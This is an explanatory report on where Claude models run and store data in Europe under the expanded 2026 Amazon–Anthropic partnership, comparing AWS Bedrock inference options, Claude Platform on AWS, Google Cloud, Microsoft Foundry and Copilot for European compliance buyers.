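# Claude infrastructure in Europe under the expanded Amazon–Anthropic partnership

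## What Amazon and Anthropic promised for Europe in April 2026

Anthropic, an American company, develops the Claude family of AI models. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, and Anthropic trains and runs much of Claude on AWS machines. On 20 April 2026 the two companies announced a large extension of this arrangement. The announcements mostly concerned chips, electricity and money, but each company included one sentence about Europe.

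Anthropic wrote that the agreement "includes expansion of inference in Asia and Europe" (inference is running a trained model to answer requests). Amazon promised slightly more, "a meaningful expansion of international inference in Asia and Europe". Both cited Claude's growing number of customers outside the United States, and neither said anything else about Europe.

### The terms of the agreement

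Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years in exchange for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude. The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The commitment covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and three generations of Trainium, its AI chip, with an option on later generations. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips.

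Anthropic expected a significant amount of Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter of 2026, Trainium3 at scale later in the year, and nearly 1 gigawatt of the two combined by the end of December. Neither company gave a date for the other 4 gigawatts.

Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and offered up to $20 billion more if certain "commercial milestones" were met. The announcements did not explain those milestones. Some detail emerged in October, when Anthropic filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and had to publish its main contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of them blacked out, including the units of capacity that unlock Amazon's money. The published contracts therefore show that the funding depends on capacity, but not how much is required.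 EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing also includes a commitment to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. The same article cites Amazon's second-quarter report, which shows that by 30 June Amazon had invested another $5 billion, leaving $15 billion of the $20 billion.

The sentence about Europe is much less specific than these terms. Neither company named a country or defined "Europe", so it is unclear whether London and Zurich are included. They set aside no share of the 5 gigawatts for the continent, so the wording allows for a few megawatts or several hundred. The dates apply to the Trainium total, regardless of where the chips are or whether they train models or answer requests. The companies did not list the models that would run on the new European capacity, though AWS decides availability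 separately for each model. They also did not guarantee that European customers' data would stay in Europe.

Anthropic came closest to addressing compliance when it said organisations could get Claude while meeting their existing governance requirements. That remark was about Claude Platform on AWS, a separate way of buying Claude, and did not address location. The launch-day wording about the platform also needs careful reading. Amazon's summary described it as available on AWS, but Anthropic amended its own page the next day to make clear that it was "coming soon".

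Amazon attached a long disclaimer about forward-looking statements, meaning statements about the future that may turn out wrong. It warned that results "could differ materially" because of energy prices, tariffs, the supply of memory chips, the delivery timing of Trainium chips and many other factors. Amazon listed "expand" and its variations among the words that mark such statements, so the disclaimer covers "a meaningful expansion". Listed American companies routinely add this kind of text to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so it isn't a sign of particular doubt about Europe. Still, it gives buyers reason to treat the expansion as an expectation.

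Some of the trade press was less careful. w.media's *Amazon expands its partnership with Anthropic with new investments* (2026) dropped the "up to" and reported that Anthropic had secured 5 gigawatts. It also added the word "infrastructure" to the companies' promise of more inference in Europe, writing that the partnership "expands international inference infrastructure", which suggests new buildings or machines. Tarre's *Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal* (2026) kept the "up to" but linked the European capacity to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Converge Digest also linked it to Bedrock, describing "expanded deployment of Claude via Amazon Bedrock across Asia and Europe".

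Anthropic mentioned extra capacity for Bedrock in one sentence and Europe in the next, but neither company said the extra Bedrock capacity would be in Europe, though it may be. Anthropic also uses AWS machines to run Claude for its own apps and developer service. New servers in Europe could be used entirely for those, in which case a company using Bedrock from Milan would notice no difference.

### Why Anthropic needed more capacity

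Anthropic was growing faster than its supply of computing power. In the April announcement, it said its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It admitted that this growth strained its infrastructure and that the surge in consumer use had hurt reliability and performance on its Free, Pro, Max and Team plans, "especially during peak hours". It said the new agreement would bring meaningful relief within three months.

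Those four plans are subscriptions to Anthropic's own apps. The list doesn't include Bedrock customers or Europeans as a group, so the admission is good evidence of a general shortage but weak evidence that European businesses in particular lacked capacity. Servers in Ohio would relieve a general shortage as well as servers in Frankfurt, as long as requests are allowed to leave Europe. Local servers matter most to customers whose requests must stay in Europe and to those for whom the extra distance causes a noticeable delay.

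Anthropic also has little computing power of its own. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company depends heavily on outside partners and has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases. Anthropic owes much of that sum however little its customers use Claude, and many of them can cut their usage at short notice. It therefore has good reason to keep every machine busy, and the easiest way to do so is to send each request wherever there is capacity. That suits customers who want speed and a low price better than those who need their requests to stay in Europe.

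### Training, inference and AWS Regions

To train a model, engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through a large cluster of chips, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference happens each time someone uses the trained model. The customer's text goes to a machine that holds the model, and the machine computes an answer and sends it back.

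A European customer can mostly ignore where Anthropic trains its models, because using Claude does not send anything to the training cluster. Where inference runs matters more, because the machine that answers a question about a medical record has to receive the record. The 5 gigawatts cover both training and inference, often on the same hardware. For example, Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, both trains Claude and serves it to customers. The 5-gigawatt figure is therefore a poor guide to how many requests AWS can answer in Europe.

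AWS groups its data centres by area into named Regions, such as eu-central-1 in Frankfurt, eu-west-3 in Paris and eu-north-1 in Stockholm. A customer chooses a Region and sends requests there. For many cloud services that choice determines where the work happens, but for Claude it often does not.

The reason lies in how Amazon Bedrock works. Bedrock offers models from several makers, Claude among them, and AWS operates it. (Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, although customers buy it through an AWS account.) When a request reaches Bedrock in Paris, Bedrock looks for a machine with room to handle it, and that machine may be in Paris or somewhere else. How far Bedrock may look depends on the option that the customer has picked. AWS's *Regional availability by models* defines three:

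| Option | Where AWS may process the request | Whom AWS recommends it to |
|---|---|---|
| In-Region | Only in the Region that received it | Customers whose rules demand a single Region |
| Geo | In any supported Region within one geography, such as the EU | Customers whose rules are tied to that geography |
| Global | In any supported commercial Region in the world | Customers with no limits on location |

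When an insurer in Lyon sends a claimant's letter to Bedrock in Paris, the inference option determines where AWS can process it. With In-Region inference, AWS processes the letter in Paris or returns an error. With Geo inference, the letter may go to Frankfurt or Stockholm but not to Virginia. With Global inference, it may go to Virginia or Tokyo. The insurer sends the letter to the same Paris address in all three cases. AWS does not offer all three options for every model in every Region, so the insurer may not be able to use the one it prefers.

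The wider options exist because demand comes in bursts. One Region may be full while another is half idle, and a larger pool of machines evens this out. In *Geographic cross-Region inference*, AWS promises higher throughput (more work done in a given time) than a single Region can provide. For some models, AWS also charges less per token (the small chunk of text by which providers bill) for Global than for Geo. A customer who keeps requests within a smaller area therefore has less spare capacity to draw on and sometimes pays more.

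### Where data is stored and where Claude runs

A data-protection officer will ask where inference runs and where the text is stored afterwards, if anyone keeps it. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* separates the two. Data residency covers where prompts, outputs and conversation history are stored, while inference residency covers where Claude processes requests and generates responses.

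Running inference in Europe doesn't mean the data is stored there, or vice versa. A machine in Frankfurt could answer the insurer's question while a log of the conversation went to the United States, or the files could be in Frankfurt while the computing happened in Ohio. Anthropic says on its help page that a setting that confines inference to the US for some business customers doesn't change where data is stored.

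Vendors use the term "data residency" inconsistently. AWS's comparison of its three options has a "Data residency" row whose entries are mostly about where AWS processes a request. Anthropic's developer documentation uses the term as a heading for both storage and inference. A buyer who reads "EU data residency" in a sales document should ask whether the seller means storage or processing, and get the answer in writing.

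### Servers in Europe and promises about Europe

More servers in Europe would not by themselves keep customers' requests or data there. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two settings for its own developer service. The setting for where inference runs accepts only "us" or "global", and the setting for where data is stored accepts only "us". Even if Anthropic already had many Trainium chips in Frankfurt, a customer in Lyon could not require a request to run on them. Under the "global" setting, the request might run in Frankfurt or in Oregon, and the stored data would belong to a US workspace either way. Global inference on Bedrock has the same limitation, since more European machines only add to the places where a request might run.

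AWS can also make a promise about Europe without expanding there, and it was doing so well before April 2026. *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), an AWS notice from September of that year, announced a worldwide routing option at a time when customers could already choose routing tied to the EU. Since 2 December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), customers can also have AWS install and run Claude in their own data centres, which fixes the location without a new AWS Region.

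To use Geo or Global inference, a customer selects an inference profile, which is a named list of the Regions where a request may run. According to AWS, the list in a geographic profile never changes after it is created, while the Global list grows as AWS adds Regions. If AWS opened a new Region in Europe, Global requests could start to run there, but requests on an existing EU profile could not until AWS published a new profile and the customer switched to it. The fixed list is inconvenient for customers who want the extra capacity, but it prevents AWS from adding Regions to a list that their lawyers have approved. Extra machines in Frankfurt or another Region already on the list would help both Geo and Global customers without any change to the profile.

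Capacity still matters to customers whose requests must stay in Europe. When the Regions on an EU profile are busy, AWS cannot send the overflow to Ohio, so the customer waits or gets an error. With Global inference, AWS can use Regions elsewhere in the world. Customers who had already confined their requests to Europe therefore have the most to gain from the expansion, but only if the new machines run the models they use, in Regions on their EU profile.

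## Which Claude models run in Europe and whether the expansion has arrived

In November 2026, a European company could use Amazon Bedrock to keep its requests to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 inside Europe. It couldn't do so with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model, because AWS offered European customers only Global inference for it.

Anthropic sells Claude in several grades. Haiku is the fastest, Sonnet is the middle grade, Opus is more capable, and Fable is the most capable that any customer can buy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

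It is harder to say whether the April agreement produced any of the European options. Neither company publishes the number of machines that run Claude in Europe, so an outsider has to rely on less direct signs:

- AWS adds European Regions in which Claude can run.
- New models reach Europe sooner after their launch.
- Customers can confine requests to a smaller area, such as a single country.
- AWS raises its quotas, the limits on how much each customer may send.
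- One of the companies announces a site or a delivery of chips for Claude in Europe.

Only the last of these would be direct evidence, because the others depend partly on routing and sales decisions, which AWS can change without installing more chips.

### Models and Regions in November 2026

AWS publishes a model card for each Claude model on Bedrock. Each card gives technical details and includes a table of Regions. The European Regions are Frankfurt, Ireland, London, Milan, Paris, Spain, Stockholm and Zurich. The table below combines five cards as they stood in November: *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Sonnet 5*, *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

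| Model | Launched | In-Region inference in Europe | EU Geo inference | Global inference | Card as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | London | All eight Regions | All eight Regions | November |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None | None | All eight Regions | 4 November |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Ireland, London, Stockholm | All eight Regions | All eight Regions | 4 November |
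| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Ireland, Stockholm | All eight Regions | All eight Regions | 3 November |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None | None | All eight Regions | 11 November |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 | September to November 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | |

The last row contains the newest models. AWS's *Anthropic*, a list of the company's models on Bedrock, included all three 5.5 models by 7 November. It describes their strengths, while the individual model cards list their Regions. A buyer should check the card for the exact version, since options often differ from one model to the next.

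The table lists a Region if customers can send requests to it, so "All eight Regions" in the Global column doesn't mean that AWS processes those requests in Europe.

For Geo inference, AWS also publishes the Regions where a request may run. A request to Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 that starts in any of the six EU Regions (Frankfurt, Ireland, Milan, Paris, Spain and Stockholm) may run in any of those six, but not in London or Zurich, which are outside the EU. A request that starts in London or Zurich may run in the Region where it started or in any of the six EU Regions.

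British and Swiss customers can use the EU profile, but it doesn't keep their requests in Britain or Switzerland. A French hospital can rely on the profile to keep processing inside the EU, as long as its software sends the requests to an EU Region.

Customers who need to keep requests within one country must use In-Region inference, because no EU country has two of these Regions. That limits them to Ireland and Sweden for Opus 5, and to those two countries and the United Kingdom for Sonnet 5. A German or French company cannot keep an Opus 5 request in its own country this way, even though AWS uses its Frankfurt and Paris Regions for Geo inference.

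Bedrock has two endpoints, the web addresses to which a customer's software sends its requests. In-Region inference in Ireland and Stockholm works only through bedrock-mantle, while AWS recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications. The London option for Sonnet 5 uses bedrock-runtime.

AWS warns on the cards for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 that at least one of each model's inference profiles is of a type that it expects to offer for fewer models, and that may never be available for new ones. The cards don't say which profile. The two Fable cards, which list only the US and Global profiles, have no such warning. Opus 4.6's only other profiles are the EU and Australian ones, so the warning probably concerns one or both of those. A European buyer should check AWS's separate list of these profiles before depending on the EU one. The warning is recent, as the September version of AWS's *Claude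 Sonnet 5* did not have it.

### Compared with the position before April

The pool of six EU Regions is older than the agreement. When AWS opened EU profiles to customers of its Zurich Region, starting with models such as Sonnet 4.5, it listed the same six locations as destinations. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.5* also shows EU Geo inference for that model, which came out in November 2025. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and its card lists the same six destinations. This copy of the card dates from November, so AWS may have added some options after the launch, but the list of Regions in a geographic profile never changes. Judged by the first sign, an increase in Regions, the expansion hasn't arrived.

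New Claude models reach Europe faster than they once did, but most of that improvement had happened by the time of the agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and arrived in European Regions that April. Opus 4.7 came to Bedrock in April 2026, the month of the agreement, and daily.dev's summary of the AWS launch post lists two European Regions among the four where customers could use it immediately. Opus 5 launched on 24 July 2026 with Ireland and Stockholm among its first Regions on AWS.

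According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Opus 4.7 also runs on a "next-generation inference engine", the software that schedules requests and assigns them to machines. Opus 4.6 does not work with the bedrock-mantle endpoint, so its successors' In-Region options in Ireland and Stockholm are new since February. But AWS must have been building the engine well before 20 April, so the agreement should not be credited with it.

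Sonnet 5 later gained a narrower option, In-Region inference in London through the recommended endpoint. Its card did not show this option on 10 September but did by 4 November. This helps British banks and hospitals that have to keep data in the country, but the gain is modest because the card for the older Opus 4.6 shows the same option in London, and Opus 5 still lacks it.

### Fable and the missing EU option

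The strongest models, by contrast, now have fewer inference options in Europe. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS announced it for two Regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. The model card of 4 November lists In-Region inference only in Northern Virginia. Every European Region, including Stockholm, offers the model only through Global inference.

AWS doesn't explain the change on the card. It happened some time after 12 June, when Anthropic suspended access to the model because of US export controls. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), written on the day service resumed, 1 July, checks for regional changes since the firm's earlier test, which suggests AWS had already rearranged the options by then.

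When Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September, AWS offered it through a US profile and the Global profile, but not a European one. A company in Toronto can therefore keep its Fable 5.1 requests within Canada and the United States, while a company in Munich has to accept processing anywhere in the world or use a different model. The card for Opus 4.6 lists all eight European Regions as destinations for its Global profile. The Fable cards don't list destinations, so it isn't clear whether Fable ever runs on European machines.

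Special rules for the model, export controls and technical limits don't explain the gap well. Fable 5.1 is what Anthropic calls a Covered Model, and AWS (2026) notes that such models carry additional rules on data retention, safety review and access. Those rules apply wherever AWS offers the model, including in the United States, where customers have a Geo option. Export controls don't stop Europeans from using the model, and the gap is only in their choice of where it runs. AWS is also technically able to confine Fable 5.1 to one place, since it offers In-Region inference for the model in GovCloud West, one of its two Regions for the US government.

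The remaining explanations are a shortage of suitable machines in Europe or a reluctance to keep the weights of the strongest models abroad, and either would fit the evidence. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run it. More chips in Europe would help with a shortage but not with a security concern.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at a lower price than Fable 5.1 and with output up to 30% faster. For European customers, the safe assumption is that it has no EU option until its card shows one. In *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November that vetted US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in GovCloud, only three weeks after Mythos 5.2 launched.

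The lack of Fable may not be a serious problem for many customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If AWS offers it with EU Geo inference, as it does Opus 5, a European company could get close to Fable's quality without sending requests outside Europe. Companies with the hardest tasks would still have to choose between using the best model and keeping their requests in Europe.

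### Quotas and reserved capacity

Quotas reveal little about whether the expansion has arrived. According to daily.dev's summary, AWS allowed each account up to 10,000 requests a minute when Opus 4.7 launched, but the summary doesn't break that number down by region. The later cards for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 give no number and list "regional factors", payment history and customer requests as reasons quotas may change. AWS can also raise a quota for everyone without adding machines, in which case customers compete for the same capacity at busy times.

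Bedrock's service tiers are a little more informative. Customers on the Reserved tier commit to a fixed term in return for dedicated throughput. The card for Opus 4.6 lists this tier as available, but the cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 do not. A European customer could therefore reserve capacity for Opus 4.6, which dates from February, but not for the models that followed the agreement. The restriction applies worldwide and may have more to do with the new engine than with scarcity. Still, if AWS had plenty of spare capacity for the newer models, it would probably sell some of it this way.

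On 2 December, more than seven months after the agreement, Amazon described dedicated computing capacity for AI as "constrained due to surging demand". The remark was partly a sales pitch, since Amazon was promoting a product that helps with the shortage, but it is consistent with the missing Reserved tier.

### Sites and chips

No European site or chip delivery has a clear public link to the April promise. The model cards don't specify whether a request runs on Trainium or Nvidia chips, so customers can't learn this from using Claude. The contracts in Anthropic's October share filing are heavily redacted and don't show whether the expansion has reached Europe.

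AWS is building in Europe. In 2024 it announced plans to spend €8.8 billion on its Frankfurt Region by the end of 2026 and €15.7 billion on data centres in Aragon, where its Spanish Region is, by 2033. Both Regions are on the EU profile, so machines there could serve Claude. But the plans cover AWS's whole business and predate the agreement by about two years. A data centre that opens in Aragon in 2026 is therefore the result of decisions AWS made before its April commitments to Anthropic.

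AWS also announced a €7.8 billion investment in its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, a separate cloud for customers who want European staff and control. The Region tables on the Claude model cards don't list it, and AWS refers its customers to a separate guide, so a model available in Frankfurt may not be available in the Sovereign Cloud.

AWS AI Factories, the service Amazon was promoting in December, runs Claude in customers' own data centres and could put it on new machines in Europe, including Trainium. Amazon named Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, among the organisations "looking to" run Claude this way. A European government could do the same and share the equipment among its agencies. These machines would serve only the customer and its chosen partners, so they would not help ordinary Bedrock customers who get errors at busy times.

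Two projects from other suppliers add no capacity to the Regions on Bedrock's EU profile and should not count towards Amazon's promise. One is the reported 133-megawatt Volta site in Norway, where AWS has no Region. Even at full size, the site would equal less than 3% of the 5 gigawatts in the Amazon agreement. The other is Anthropic's deal with Nscale. Nscale is a British data-centre company, but the deal is for capacity in West Virginia.

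### The Asian half of the promise

The companies promised more inference in both Asia and Europe, but more has visibly changed in Asia. Blanco (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur en AWS* that on 29 September AWS began offering In-Region inference for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Seoul and for Sonnet 5 in Singapore. In-country inference in India followed around October. The September card for Sonnet 5 had no Indian profile, but the November cards for both models have one that keeps requests in Mumbai and Hyderabad.

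In early 2026, a customer in Frankfurt could already confine Opus 4.6 to the EU, while the model's card lists only Global inference for Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference for latest Anthropic Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models* announced in February that customers in five Asian markets could use Global inference, which gave them access to Claude without any control over where their requests were processed. India now has two Regions that share requests, which no EU country has, so an Indian bank gets some protection against a busy Region without its requests leaving the country.

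Japan's case shows that these options may not be permanent. In October 2025, AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5* (2025) announced that customers in Japan and Australia could keep requests within their own country. Australia still has this option for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but Tokyo and Osaka have only Global inference for both. A Japanese company that relied on the local option for compliance would have to stay on an older model or allow its requests to leave Japan.

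### What can be credited to the agreement

Several options that European customers now use predate the agreement, so they can't be results of it. These include the six-Region EU pool, access to it from Zurich, and Global inference from Europe. The In-Region options in Ireland and Stockholm depend on an engine that AWS introduced in the month of the announcement, too early for any new capacity to have contributed.

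The London option for Sonnet 5 and the new options in Seoul, Singapore and India fit the timing of the expansion better. They appeared between September and early November, after the date by which Anthropic expected a significant amount of new Trainium2 capacity. That capacity could plausibly have made them possible, either directly or by freeing other machines. But AWS was adding local options in Asia and Australia six months before the April agreement, and it might have added these anyway. Neither company has publicly connected any of the four to the agreement.

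An EU profile for a Fable model would be stronger evidence that the expansion has arrived, because it would close the clearest gap in what Europeans can buy. In-Region inference in Frankfurt or Paris would also be stronger evidence. AWS already runs Opus 5 there for Geo customers but won't commit to handling all of a customer's requests locally. A megawatt figure for Claude in Europe would be better evidence than either, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published one.

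## Choosing among the ways to buy Claude in Europe

A European company can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, directly from Anthropic, through Google or Microsoft, as part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, or through an AWS account on a platform that Anthropic runs. These routes offer many of the same models, but only some let a customer keep requests in Europe.

The best clue to whether customers can choose Europe as the service's location is who runs it. They can if Amazon or Google does, but if Anthropic does, they can generally choose only between the United States and the whole world. Copilot is harder to classify because Microsoft sells it and is responsible for the data, while Anthropic works as Microsoft's subcontractor.

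The operator is usually also the data processor. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a data processor handles personal data on a customer's instructions, and the two must have a contract. Switching routes can therefore mean a new contract and a new legal review, even if the customer's software hardly changes.

### Anthropic's own API and apps

Developers can use Claude directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic then runs the models and is the data processor. Neither of Anthropic's two location settings, `inference_geo` and workspace geo, has a European option.

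The `inference_geo` setting controls where Claude computes an answer. A developer can add it to each request, or an administrator can set a default for a workspace, which is a section of the customer's account with its own settings. In late November 2026 the two options were still "us", which carries a surcharge, and "global", the default. Administrators can also restrict a workspace to one of these values, and the API then rejects requests that specify the other.

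Workspace geo controls where Anthropic stores data and where it does some supporting work, such as converting images and running code. Because "us" is the only value, Anthropic would convert an attached scan in the United States even if the request ran in Frankfurt. The customer sets the value when creating the workspace and can't change it later, so if Anthropic adds a European value, existing customers will probably have to create new workspaces to use it.

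*EU-Region für Claude* (Cornelißen, 2026) listed the same values in August, so Anthropic released several new models in the autumn without adding a location.

Each response also includes a field showing where inference ran, and customers can log it. The example in Anthropic's documentation reads "us". A customer shouldn't count on this field to prove that a particular "global" request ran in Europe.

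Some business customers can confine inference to the United States, but Anthropic advertises European residency only through other companies' clouds. Its table of regional availability has columns for Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry, but none for its own API or apps.

A company can partly get around this for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by connecting it to another provider's cloud. In *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Sondre (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for this arrangement. Anthropic's statements about data residency and about sending no conversation data to Anthropic applied only when the provider was Bedrock or Vertex. A company that wants both Cowork and European processing would have to use one of those two.

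### Claude Platform on AWS

Claude Platform on AWS is available in European Regions, but that does not mean it keeps data in Europe. AWS (2026) announced the service's general release on 11 May and listed Dublin, London, Frankfurt, Milan, Zurich, Paris and Stockholm among the places where customers could use it. A buyer who has read about Bedrock's Frankfurt Region could easily mistake the new service for Bedrock with more features and assume that its data stays in Europe.

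But Anthropic operates this service, and according to the same announcement, customer data leaves AWS's security boundary. AWS aims it at customers who "do not have specific regional data residency requirements". Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* warns that "data may not reside in AWS", that inference may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud", and that parts of the service may move without notice.

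The AWS Region determines which endpoint receives a request and where AWS manages access permissions, audit logs and billing. The request then goes to Anthropic, which may run it in any of its data centres worldwide. Only the `inference_geo` parameter can restrict where it runs, and it accepts the same two values as on Anthropic's own API.

Suppose a retailer in Munich opens a workspace in Frankfurt. Its software sends requests to an address containing Frankfurt's Region code. AWS bills the retailer and scopes the audit logs to Frankfurt. If the retailer uses its own encryption key, the key must be there too. Claude might still be processing customers' complaints in Ohio, but someone who checked only the AWS account would see just Frankfurt.

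Anthropic warns customers during sign-up that it processes their content outside AWS. But the person who clicks through that screen may be a developer who wants to try a new feature, and the data-protection officer may never see the warning.

New models and most new features arrive on the platform the same day as on Anthropic's own API. Developers also get Agent Skills (packaged instructions for tasks such as producing spreadsheets) and a protected environment where Claude can run code. The platform's capacity is separate from Bedrock's, so a company can use it as a backup when Bedrock is busy.

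That last use is risky for a company with European data restrictions. If its software automatically switches from an EU profile on Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS when Bedrock returns errors, requests will leave the EU profile at the busiest times. The data processor also changes from AWS to Anthropic. Anthropic's July documentation says the company doesn't retain inputs or outputs on Bedrock, although its most capable models now have extra rules. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers have to ask Anthropic for zero data retention, and Anthropic advises them to confirm that they have it before moving important work.

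A company can use both services if it separates the data. It might send personal data through Bedrock and use Claude Platform on AWS for public documents or code that contains no secrets. An AWS administrator can enforce this with access rules that block the platform's inference actions for whole teams.

### Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to companies that have strict regional data-residency requirements or need AWS to be the only processor of their data. On Bedrock, AWS is the data processor, and customers can restrict processing to Europe with Geo or In-Region inference if the model supports it.

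According to Anthropic, regional endpoints keep both storage and processing in the chosen geography. Anthropic doesn't promise this for global endpoints, so a Bedrock contract alone doesn't guarantee that data will be stored and processed in Europe.

Customers give up some features in return. In July, Bedrock didn't support Agent Skills or the setting that developers use to turn on Anthropic's beta features. Other features arrived on Amazon's schedule. A company that mostly summarises documents or answers customers' questions may never need the missing features, but one that wants Claude to run code in Anthropic's own environment will have to find another way to do it.

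### Google Cloud

Google's cloud has two versions of Claude with nearly identical names. Anthropic calls one "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)" and the other "Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed)".

The Google-managed version resembles Bedrock. Anthropic groups the two as services that its partners operate, with regional prices that the partners set themselves. The Anthropic-managed version resembles Claude Platform on AWS. It uses `inference_geo`, which lets customers choose whether to run inference in the United States or anywhere in the world.

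Anthropic's table of regional availability lists Europe for "GCP Vertex", Google's service for running AI models. The table doesn't use the two longer names, but this must mean the Google-managed version, since the other has no European option. A buyer should check that the order form names the Google-managed version.

On both AWS and Google, if the service accepts `inference_geo`, Anthropic operates it and the customer can't confine requests to Europe.

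Google is presumably the data processor for the version it manages, as AWS is on Bedrock, and Anthropic is presumably the processor for the other version. The buyer should confirm this in the contract.

In late November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the models available through regional deployment, leaving out Fable and the newer 5.5 models. The list covered all the clouds together, so it may have been out of date for Google, but a buyer shouldn't assume that Google offers a European endpoint for a model that isn't on it.

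### Microsoft Foundry

Foundry lets customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, run AI models from several makers, much as Bedrock does for Amazon's cloud customers, but the arrangement for Claude is different. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, even when the models run on Azure machines.

Foundry customers could choose between two hosting options as of late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. "Hosted on Azure" uses Microsoft's infrastructure and covers the newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. "Hosted on Anthropic" uses Anthropic's infrastructure and covers every Claude model on Foundry, including Fable 5.2.

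With Azure hosting, any prompts and answers Anthropic retains stay on Azure, including those its safety systems flag for review. Anthropic keeps records that contain no prompts or answers, such as safety scores, identifiers and billing data, on its own systems. Storing data on Azure does not necessarily keep it in Europe, because Azure has data centres all over the world.

The name of a European Azure region can be misleading in the same way as an AWS Region. In March, Microsoft let customers deploy Claude only from projects in East US 2 or Sweden Central. Many Europeans would naturally have picked Sweden. But the project's region and the deployment type do different jobs:

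- The region is where the customer creates the Foundry resource, which contains its security and billing settings.
- The deployment type determines where inference may run. "Global Standard" allows it anywhere, while "US Data Zone Standard" keeps it in the United States.

If a customer has a Swedish resource and a Global Standard deployment, their requests may therefore run in Sweden or elsewhere in the world. The customer can't keep requests within the EU by choosing a different deployment type, because Claude has no EU data zone on Foundry.

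Before Azure hosting arrived, Anthropic's own infrastructure handled requests even when the customer selected Sweden Central or Germany West Central, as a moderator on Microsoft's forum confirmed in answer to Sondre's April question. Azure hosting has since moved some of the work onto Microsoft's machines, but it does not restrict processing to Europe.

At least one large customer reportedly refused the arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial companies and whose client, "a big Dutch bank", doesn't allow Anthropic models through Foundry because of it. The account is second-hand, and both the user and the bank are unnamed, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are. But the bank's technical objection was sound, and Anthropic's November documentation shows that it still applies.

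This surprises Azure customers, according to InfoQ, because Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure and offers an EU data zone for them. An IT architect at an outpatient cancer-care organisation told fellow users that his team had chosen those models because it needed guaranteed inference in the EU. A company that got approval for OpenAI's models on Azure can't assume the approval also covers Claude, even though both appear in the same catalogue and on the same bill.

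Anthropic's regional compliance page is inconsistent about whether Foundry offers European deployment. Its table marks Foundry in Europe as "Coming soon", but a later answer lists Foundry among the services through which European customers can choose "country-specific deployment options". The table is right, since the technical documentation from the same week lists only global and US deployments. In April and July, the page gave "2026" as the date for European support, but by late November 2026 Anthropic had replaced the year with "soon".

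### Claude inside Microsoft Copilot

Many employees will first use Claude through Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office software. Their employers don't need a contract with Anthropic. Microsoft is the data processor, and Anthropic is its subprocessor, a company that a processor uses to handle some of the data. Microsoft says its own product terms and data-protection agreement apply.

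Microsoft promises to store and process eligible customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), an area it calls the EU Data Boundary. Until now, it has excluded Claude from this promise. It also switched Claude off by default for customers in that area and in the United Kingdom. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, warned in June that Claude requests in Copilot left Azure for Anthropic's data centres, most of them in the United States.

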